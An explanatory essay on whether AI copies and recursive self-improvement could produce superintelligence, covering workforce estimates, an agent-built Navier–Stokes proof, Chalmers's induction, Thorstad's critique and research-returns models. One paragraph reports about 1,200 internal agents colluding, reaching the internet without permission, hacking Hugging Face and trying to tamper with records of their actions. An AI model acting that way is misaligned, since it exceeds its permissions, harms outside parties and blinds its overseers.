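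Growth could continue for some years before it meets such limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that existing trends can probably last until 2030 unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, or chips or energy run short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts slower growth because larger computing clusters take longer to plan and build. If each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the time this takes, a cluster that simple extrapolation predicts for around 2030 would arrive around 2035.

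Genewein and colleagues also consider what would happen if investment stopped growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload by three quarters each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The prices that developers charge for a given level of performance have fallen even faster since 2023, though competition explains part of the fall.

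These savings apply to AI of a fixed ability. If human-level AI needs a much larger model than today's, developers will start with fewer copies. They may also spend much of their new computing power on training and experiments. A decade of growth could therefore produce far fewer than ten billion copies for each one today, though the workforce could still be enormous.

### How many researchers one company could run

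Existing computers may already be enough to run such a workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level in AI research. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Adding millions more might not make AI research accelerate, because discoveries may get harder to make as the workforce grows.

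The estimate depends on counting tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

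10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

This calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models do, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for paying customers. It also assumes that a model's eight-hour run is worth a human's eight-hour workday, although a model can write half a million tokens without making progress.

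Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which introduced the method in October 2025, shows how much the estimate depends on the conversion from tokens to workers. A conversion based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, gave 80 million workers. One based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks gave between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It counted only work that AI could already do.

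An older method divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's. On Epoch AI's figures, this gives only about 100,000 workers, still around ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies at the time. The number would be small only if human-level AI were extremely expensive to run. *Counting AGIs* argues that in that case the world would be virtually unchanged just after human-level AI arrived. By contrast, a hundred million copies as productive as typical American workers would be more like doubling the US workforce.

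Even with a correct count of the workers, we would not know how much they could achieve. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They avoid part of this problem by assuming expert-level AI, but the best experts also differ greatly in what they discover.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI put a large group of AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is enough to settle the problem as the institute officially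 stated it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents did it. They ran on an unreleased model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

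The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. By Chan and colleagues' conversion, those tokens equal 260,000 researcher-days, or about a thousand working years, in less than four days.

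Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If it was $4 million, each million tokens cost about $30, compared with the $10 that Epoch AI used as GPT-5's price a year earlier. Costs and prices are not strictly comparable, but the figures suggest that a much stronger model need not be vastly more expensive to run. If the cost per token tripled, Chan and colleagues' central estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to about 7 million, still within their range. If costs fell by 75% each year, a $4 million run would cost about $4 after ten years.

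It is harder to say how much of the success came from the number of agents. OpenAI has not reported how 100 or 1,000 agents would have done on the same problem. The model was new, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the effort, so the agents became more capable as well as more numerous. People also decided which problems should get more agents.

The agents also had human work to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for a fluid without friction, but only with an outside force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to find a similar construction with a smooth force.

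There is also a dispute over credit. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been solving closely related problems with the help of several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI may have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If OpenAI did benefit in either way, the proof would be slightly weaker evidence of what agents can do by themselves, though no less likely to be correct.

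### Where copies get in one another's way

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running much faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. Whether they would depends on how well they can work together. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and a second copy of a paper adds almost no knowledge.

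Some steps also have to happen one after another. Trammell imagines a robot factory that hires more and more engineers to raise its productivity. Productivity will not double in ten minutes however many it hires, because the engineers must find possible improvements, install them, test them and use the results to plan the next round. A good simulator would let them test more ideas in parallel, but someone has to build it first.

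Other problems grow so quickly that extra workers help little. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations, so ten billion times as many workers could handle only about 33 more choices in the same time. Chess is also far too large to search exhaustively, so chess programs succeed by judging which moves are worth examining. That judgement is closer to what Bostrom calls quality than to speed or numbers. A large group can look for such shortcuts, but its size does not guarantee that it will find them.

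Coordination gets harder as a group grows. If every pair of agents in a group of 10,000 exchanged one message, they would send about 50 million messages, compared with the 2.7 million that OpenAI's agents sent. Large groups therefore have to decide who needs to know what. Human organisations use layers of managers for this, which makes them slow. AI groups might need fewer layers, since an AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly. New copies can also start with everything the others know, and Trammell adds that they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. He expects coordination to improve greatly, but only once, when AI researchers replace human ones, and the limits to return once groups grow larger.

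The history of science gives mixed evidence on whether more scientists produce more progress. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much. He blamed poor organisation and concluded that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, suggested instead that experiments in his field had become steadily harder because people had already done the easy ones. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The reader's figures fit both explanations, since both predict fewer discoveries per scientist.

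Copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes, much more so than human researchers do. If ten reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a proof, and they err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If they are copies with the same blind spot, the chance is still 30%. Real copies fall between these two cases, because chance and different instructions make their answers vary. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

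Developers can make groups of AIs more diverse. OpenAI encouraged its groups to explore different approaches, and Trammell expects AI teams eventually to become more diverse than human ones, because developers can reshape a neural network far more easily than a brain. Genewein and colleagues report that, for now, AI groups often gain their efficiency from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation. They consider it an open question how much more near-identical models can achieve together than separately.

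Agents can also misbehave as a group. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

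A group of copies therefore cannot rely on its members to catch one another's mistakes as a varied group of people might. OpenAI used Lean as an independent check, which would have rejected a faulty proof however many agents endorsed it. A million copies drafting an economic policy would have no such check, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the policy was sound. Extra workers should help most when they can divide up the problem and something outside the group can verify the answer.

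How much they help even there is largely unmeasured. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat work or slow one another down. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far that point moves.

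## From better than human to far better than human

The owners of a human-level AI could set copies of it to work designing a better AI. If the new AI were also a better designer, it could design something better still, and many small improvements might add up to a very large one. The idea is Good's, and Chalmers turns it into a proof by induction, which has to show that the first step holds and that each step leads to the next.

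### A chain of designers

The series starts with AI₁, the first greater-than-human AI. Its creator, whether a person or a machine, is AI₀. Chalmers writes δ for the gap in intelligence between the two, and counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another if the gap between them is at least δ. AI₁ creates AI₂, which is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. If the series continues for long enough, it reaches superintelligence, as the amplification premise claims.

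Each AI has to be able to create the next. Chalmers derives this from the assumption that an AI significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could build. AI₀ could build AI₁, so AI₁ can build something at least δ more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to every later system. He calls the assumption the proportionality thesis because it means that skill at designing intelligent systems always grows in proportion to the designer's intelligence.

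McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every increase must be at least δ. He is right, but the definitions cannot guarantee that an AI able to take the next step will exist, so McDermott's objection becomes a doubt about the proportionality thesis.

Even steps of a fixed size might not add up to much if superintelligence were far enough away. Chalmers therefore suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence after n generations has grown by a factor of 1.1^n. This passes 100 when n exceeds

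ln 100 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

so the series reaches superintelligence in 49 generations. But suppose, as in Chalmers's own example of failure, that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

and the series stops about 21% above its starting point however many generations follow.

Halving the gain each time is a severe case. If each gain is only 1% smaller than the one before (10%, then 9.9%, then about 9.8%), intelligence passes 100 times its starting value in the 65th generation and levels off at about 17,000 times. If each gain is 3% smaller, it levels off at about 26 times and never reaches 100. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with superintelligence if they diminish slowly enough. The two cases would be very hard to tell apart in advance, because after five generations intelligence is at 1.60 times its starting value in the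 first and 1.57 times in the second.

Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for one type of AI that people can build, for one size of step, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The series could start well below human level, with a system that can improve itself or design better systems, though Chalmers doubts that such systems exist and regards humans as the clearest case of a designer good enough to start.

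His positive case for the thesis is short. He suggests that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. Among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

### The argument without intelligence

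The induction seems to depend on a single quantity called intelligence, which Müller and others doubt exists. Chalmers avoids this by replacing intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

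G′ is the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. Suppose people build AI₁ with δ times as much G as they have, where δ is more than 1. Self-amplification means that multiplying G by δ multiplies G′ by at least δ. People could build a system with AI₁'s level of G, so AI₁ can build a system, AI₂, with at least δ times that level. AI₂ can then do the same, and G grows without limit unless a defeater prevents it.

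H rises too, though perhaps more slowly. If G grows 10% a generation and must grow a thousandfold for H to grow a hundredfold, that takes 73 generations, rather than the 49 it would take if H grew as fast as G. H need not rise in the designers themselves. Chalmers gives the example of happiness, which has no obvious connection with programming. A brilliant designer may be no happier than a poor one but much better at creating happy systems, if it chooses to.

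The objection that intelligence is not one thing does not defeat this version, but Chalmers has to show separately that each ability that matters, such as science, persuasion, warfare or peacemaking, has some link to the ability that amplifies itself. He concedes that the strength of these links is an open question.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers calls an obstacle structural if it keeps any ability from amplifying itself for long enough. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level, although it would be a coincidence if evolution had brought us so close to it. Or better minds might be possible, but people might lack the skill to build the first one. This is less of a worry now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but adds that a limited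 gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

A correlation obstacle arises if AI's programming ability rises sharply but the abilities people care about do not rise with it. This is a realistic concern because GPT-6 Astra's results were uneven. It solved nearly all of a set of expert physics problems, then misread its own small experiment. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) gives a reason to expect such unevenness to continue, which is that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers. Even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce a system that succeeds at tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate its work. AI could then improve its own efficiency as far as possible and still fail to surpass people in every area that matters.

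Chalmers replies that design ability should at least correlate with the ability to create systems that are good at other things. This is plausible when the designer can recognize good work. But a better programmer may be no better at judging whether the system it has built gives sound advice on a peace treaty.

Chalmers also calls manifestation obstacles "defeaters". They include wars, shortages, bans and the AI systems' own motivations. A greater-than-human AI might choose not to build a successor because its developers trained it not to, or because it saw that a successor would not serve its interests. It might also stop others from building one. A single AI with a strong desire for more intelligent successors could overcome these motivational defeaters if it came first, but if it came later, other AIs might already be in control. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely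 reason superintelligence would not arrive, though they don't affect whether anyone could build it.

### The choice of scale

A critic can make the induction fail by measuring intelligence differently, without changing any fact about AI. Suppose that the most intelligent human scores 100 and each generation of AI scores 10% more than the last. After 49 generations the score is above 10,000. If we instead use the base-10 logarithm of each score, the human scores 2 and the final AI just over 4, so a hundredfold gain becomes a doubling. The gains also appear to diminish, from about 2% in the first generation to 1% in the last.

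The apparent rate of progress in chess AI depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so gaining 400 points multiplies those odds by ten against a fixed opponent. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in odds. Writers who report "only linear" progress have chosen one of two reasonable scales. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes the same difficulty for claims about an intelligence explosion in general.

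Chalmers answers by allowing only measures that fit people's intuitive judgements, so that everyone would recognise a hundredfold increase as superintelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be distorted by their human point of view. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, which is enough to make the conclusion important. Both of Chalmers's replies are reasonable, but they leave "10% more intelligent", and therefore the proportionality thesis, without an exact meaning.

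Ord shows that if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, it also does so when measured on many other scales, such as a logarithmic one. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may be slower than exponential on another.

Some measures can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only risen to 100%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the "time horizon", which rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Ord makes a similar criticism of this measure.

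A machine's abilities do not depend on the scale used to measure them. On any scale, it either can or cannot outperform tens of thousands of experts working for a decade, as the DeepMind definition requires. The choice of scale therefore matters a great deal for claims that progress will accelerate, but much less for claims that AI will eventually pass a test of that kind.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

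In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes the next step, the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human through a sustained period of accelerating growth.

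Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim, one that starts out improbable and needs strong evidence. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow. A thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubles every two years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have therefore assumed hyperbolic growth, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

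Bostrom gets this result from an equation in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied to it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. He assumes that effort rises in line with the AI's intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that every improvement makes the next one easier. The rate of growth is then proportional to I², which produces the hyperbola. If recalcitrance stayed the same, growth would be exponential.

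Bostrom's evidence was that computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort had risen enormously, because ideas get harder to find, and that doubling computing capacity had not doubled any system's intelligence. This is a good objection, because Bostrom's model shows what would follow if improvement kept getting easier, but the history he cites gives no reason to believe that it does.

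Thorstad also gives the example of human population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. For much of the century, this growth fitted an exponential or even a hyperbolic curve. A well-known model from 1960 implied that, if the pattern continued, population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

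The example is a reason not to extend any hyperbola to its end, but it is less useful for predicting where AI will level off. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate of population had risen roughly in proportion to population over a million years. Growth of this kind therefore continued for a very long time before it stopped, and anyone who predicted its end in most earlier centuries would have been wrong. Population growth also slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, which resembles a motivational defeater more than a structural limit.

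### Hardware and ability

Thorstad also argues that huge increases in hardware have produced much smaller gains in ability. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power had grown exponentially but performance only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow much faster than exponentially.

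The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks because it relies on Elo ratings. The same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to propose a measure on which ability has grown exponentially, and the odds of winning are one such measure. But he also asks them to show that a gain on their measure brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI, and multiplying a program's odds of winning at chess by ten doesn't make it ten times better at designing AI. Neither side can therefore settle the question with the game data.

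Hardware is also only one way to improve AI. The proportionality thesis concerns designers, and it would be false if better designers could not make proportionately better systems. A poor return from adding chips to an existing program does not show that they couldn't.

*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), which replies to recent sceptics including Thorstad, prompted a similar dispute. A commenter objected that AI models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy, so twice the computing power should not count as twice the researchers. One co-author responded that an extra copy of an AI researcher works on a different question at the same time, rather than answering the same question more accurately.

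He added an example about Ava, a talented researcher whom a company could duplicate. Companies that hire more people draw on a limited pool of talent, so later recruits tend to be less able, whereas every copy of Ava would be as good as the original. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink, because they would all share her blind spots. It is unclear which effect would be larger in a group of thousands.

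### Turing as evidence

One of Thorstad's two complaints about Chalmers's use of Turing is that the example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can agree that a small gain in ability brought large returns then and still deny that it will do so after dozens of rounds of self-improvement.

Ord's mathematics supports this complaint but also limits what sceptics can conclude from it. In his models, whether growth runs away depends on the entire relationship between an AI's ability and its rate of improvement. A short stretch of growth isn't enough to tell, because slow growth in one place can be offset by fast growth in another. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, yet continuing the pattern would never produce an infinite value.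 By the same reasoning, a period of disappointing returns would not prove that an explosion was impossible. Ord still treats such measurements as evidence, though limited.

The other complaint is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If so, being more intelligent does not always make someone a better designer, and the same may be true of AI.

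Chalmers can avoid the confusion by letting G in his G and H argument be design skill itself. Thorstad anticipates this and objects that the Turing example then fails, because Turing's machines had little or no ability to design anything and the gap in design skill between Turing and an average person was not small. This criticism of the example is convincing. It leaves Chalmers without good evidence for the thesis, but it gives no reason to think the thesis is false. Better examples have also become available since Chalmers wrote. Ord mentions AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. These systems have some design skill, so researchers can now study whether that skill helps to produce more design skill.

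### Arriving slowly

Chalmers doesn't specify in any step of his induction how long a generation takes. If each of the 49 generations took two years, superintelligence would arrive after 98 years. At six months each it would take about 25 years, and at one month each about four. Only the four-year case looks much like an explosion, though the 25-year case also falls within the decades that Chalmers allows.

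Chalmers expects later generations to take less time because the designers will run on faster hardware. In the extreme version, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, each generation doubles the designers' speed. If the first takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Ord argues that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per generation falls towards zero quickly enough. Making each generation's improvement larger is not enough, because finitely many finite improvements never add up to infinity.

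He thinks it very unlikely that the time can fall to zero. Developers may be able to redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a new initial training method takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. If Solomonoff's generations stopped getting shorter once they took a month, the first five would last 46.5 months and the other 44 a month each, so reaching the 49th would take about seven and a half years instead of just under four. A minimum generation time rules out Bostrom's infinity at 18 months but delays a hundredfold gain by only a few years.

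In Ord's own view, AI progress speeds up while machines take over from human researchers, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. The ceiling could be low or extremely high, and we can't tell which from the shape of the early curve.

Most of Thorstad's objections concern how fast AI can improve. His demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable when someone predicts years of hyperbolic growth, but it has much less force against a prediction that AI will far surpass people after many decades of ordinary research. The weaknesses in Bostrom's model and the disappointing returns from hardware also count against a rapid rise, but they do not set an upper limit on AI's abilities. Thorstad says that his reasons do not make the singularity hypothesis physically impossible. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes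 only slightly beyond what people already know.

An objection threatens feasibility if it implies that the series stops short of superintelligence. A low ceiling on intelligence would have this effect, and so would gains that shrink too quickly, as in the example that ended at 21%. The population forecast may or may not threaten feasibility, since growth could level off before or after AI becomes superintelligent. If skill at design did not correlate with other abilities, the machines would be superb software designers but no better than people at much else. If greater intelligence brought no extra skill at design, Chalmers's induction would fail. People could still improve AI themselves, as they do now, or combine many capable copies into a collective, but without the feedback that was supposed to make progress accelerate.

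Superintelligence could arrive so slowly that its arrival would hardly matter. The economist Robin Hanson argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same increase in intelligence without AI. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which might match a greater-than-human AI but not a superintelligence. By Hanson's own account, culture had taken about 100,000 years to produce an increase as large as the one from mouse to human.

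Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend positions between such slow growth and Bostrom's hyperbola. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

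This claim is more modest than the one Thorstad tried to refute, and his arguments do little to weaken it. A tenfold speed-up in AI research would produce a decade of progress every year, and Ord warns that this would bring many of the same dangers even if progress never got any faster.

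## Research returns and bottlenecks

When AI does AI research, better AI enlarges the research workforce, but researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists have a standard equation for comparing these opposing effects, and several groups have tried to estimate its values for AI. Unlike the proportionality thesis, which depends on an undefined unit of intelligence, the equation uses quantities that people can at least try to measure.

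### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. Let R stand for research effort, such as the number of researchers. The equation, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve to 2^(−0.4), or about 76% of what it was.

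As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to

A^(λ − β).

Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on how λ compares with β. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

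Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so that r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the first ten take just under three years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The eleventh takes about six weeks. Now suppose λ is 0.32 and β is 0.4, so that r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.08), or about 1.06, times as long as the last. If the first doubling again takes six months, the same thousandfold gain takes six and a half years, and the eleventh doubling takes more than ten months.

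Even in the second case, efficiency in this equation rises without limit, though at a falling percentage rate. An r below 1 would therefore rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but not superintelligence itself. Ord points out that efficiency has no ceiling here because the equation has a simple form, and that in more flexible equations it can level off.

### Estimates of the returns

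Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three branches of AI. They measured output using earlier estimates of how fast better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result, and measured input by counting the papers published in each branch. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists other estimates, including one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli also adds a new estimate based on the cost of running AI.

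| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

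Only the first range lies wholly above 1.

Chan and colleagues worked out how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill were right. Averaged over the three branches, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

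after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This assumes that AI has taken over all the research, that r stays the same throughout, and that nothing else gets in the way.

The 17-month estimate is less certain than the value of r, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio is more reliable. If we keep the ratio but lower λ to 0.6, reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers take over from thousands of people.

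The ratio has problems too. Counting papers on language models misses research in other fields that language models draw on. For example, many of them use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Computing power also grew quickly during the period the data cover, and some algorithms only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves on older designs by a wider margin when developers have more computing power. An estimate that credits all of this improvement to software will make r too high for a world in which computing power stops growing. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

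The equation itself may not hold when research effort grows very fast. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress instantly, even though some steps have to happen one after another.

### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that agriculture, drug development and computer hardware all needed much more research than before to keep progressing at the same rate. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, but each doubling took roughly 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s.

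An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chips went through about 20 doublings over the same four decades or so, so r was close to 5, well above 1. That figure is somewhat too high for comparison with the AI estimates, because Bloom and colleagues measured research by money spent, which pays for equipment as well as people. Still, ideas can get much harder to find while each doubling of effort continues to produce several doublings of performance.

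Better chips improved engineers' design tools but did little to increase the number of engineers, whom the industry had to recruit from the human population. As a result, chips did not improve explosively. If AI research were fully automated, better AI would also enlarge the research workforce. Diminishing returns would then stop progress from accelerating only if ideas got harder to find faster than that workforce grew. The central estimate for computer chess suggests this could happen.

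### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, which takes computing power. When software gets more efficient, a company can run more AI researchers on its chips, but it does not get more chips for their experiments. Research effort might then grow much more slowly than the number of researchers.

Ho and Whitfill made a rough correction for this. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research. After adjusting these figures, they put computing at about two-thirds of the cost of research and labour at one-third. If each input contributes in proportion to its share of the cost, adding AI labour alone achieves only a third as much as adding both. The effective returns are then a third of r, so an explosion would require an r above 3. Even the highest estimate, 1.89 for language models, falls to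 0.63.

That correction still lets companies make up for a lack of experiments by adding more and more researchers. Economists also use formulas in which they can do so only up to a point. Davidson considers one of these in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Its key parameter, ρ, is zero in Ho and Whitfill's correction, and the further it falls below zero, the more research depends on having both inputs. At −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. One can see where this comes from by giving labour and computing equal weight, in which case the limit is

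2^(1/0.2) = 2^5 = 32.

If ρ were −1, the limit would be 2, and computing power would allow hardly any explosion. If the limit were 30, companies could fit a decade of software progress into four months before reaching it.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace computing power in AI research, and their answer depended on what size of experiment they assumed researchers need. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of any size, labour replaces computing power fairly well. If they need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, the two are strong complements, so extra labour achieves little without more computing power.

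Better algorithms do not remove the second problem. Suppose a company's chips can run ten large experiments a month. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training lets the company run the same ten experiments on half the chips, but the company will also use the algorithm to train its next model at twice the effective scale. If the experiments have to grow to match, it can still run only ten a month.

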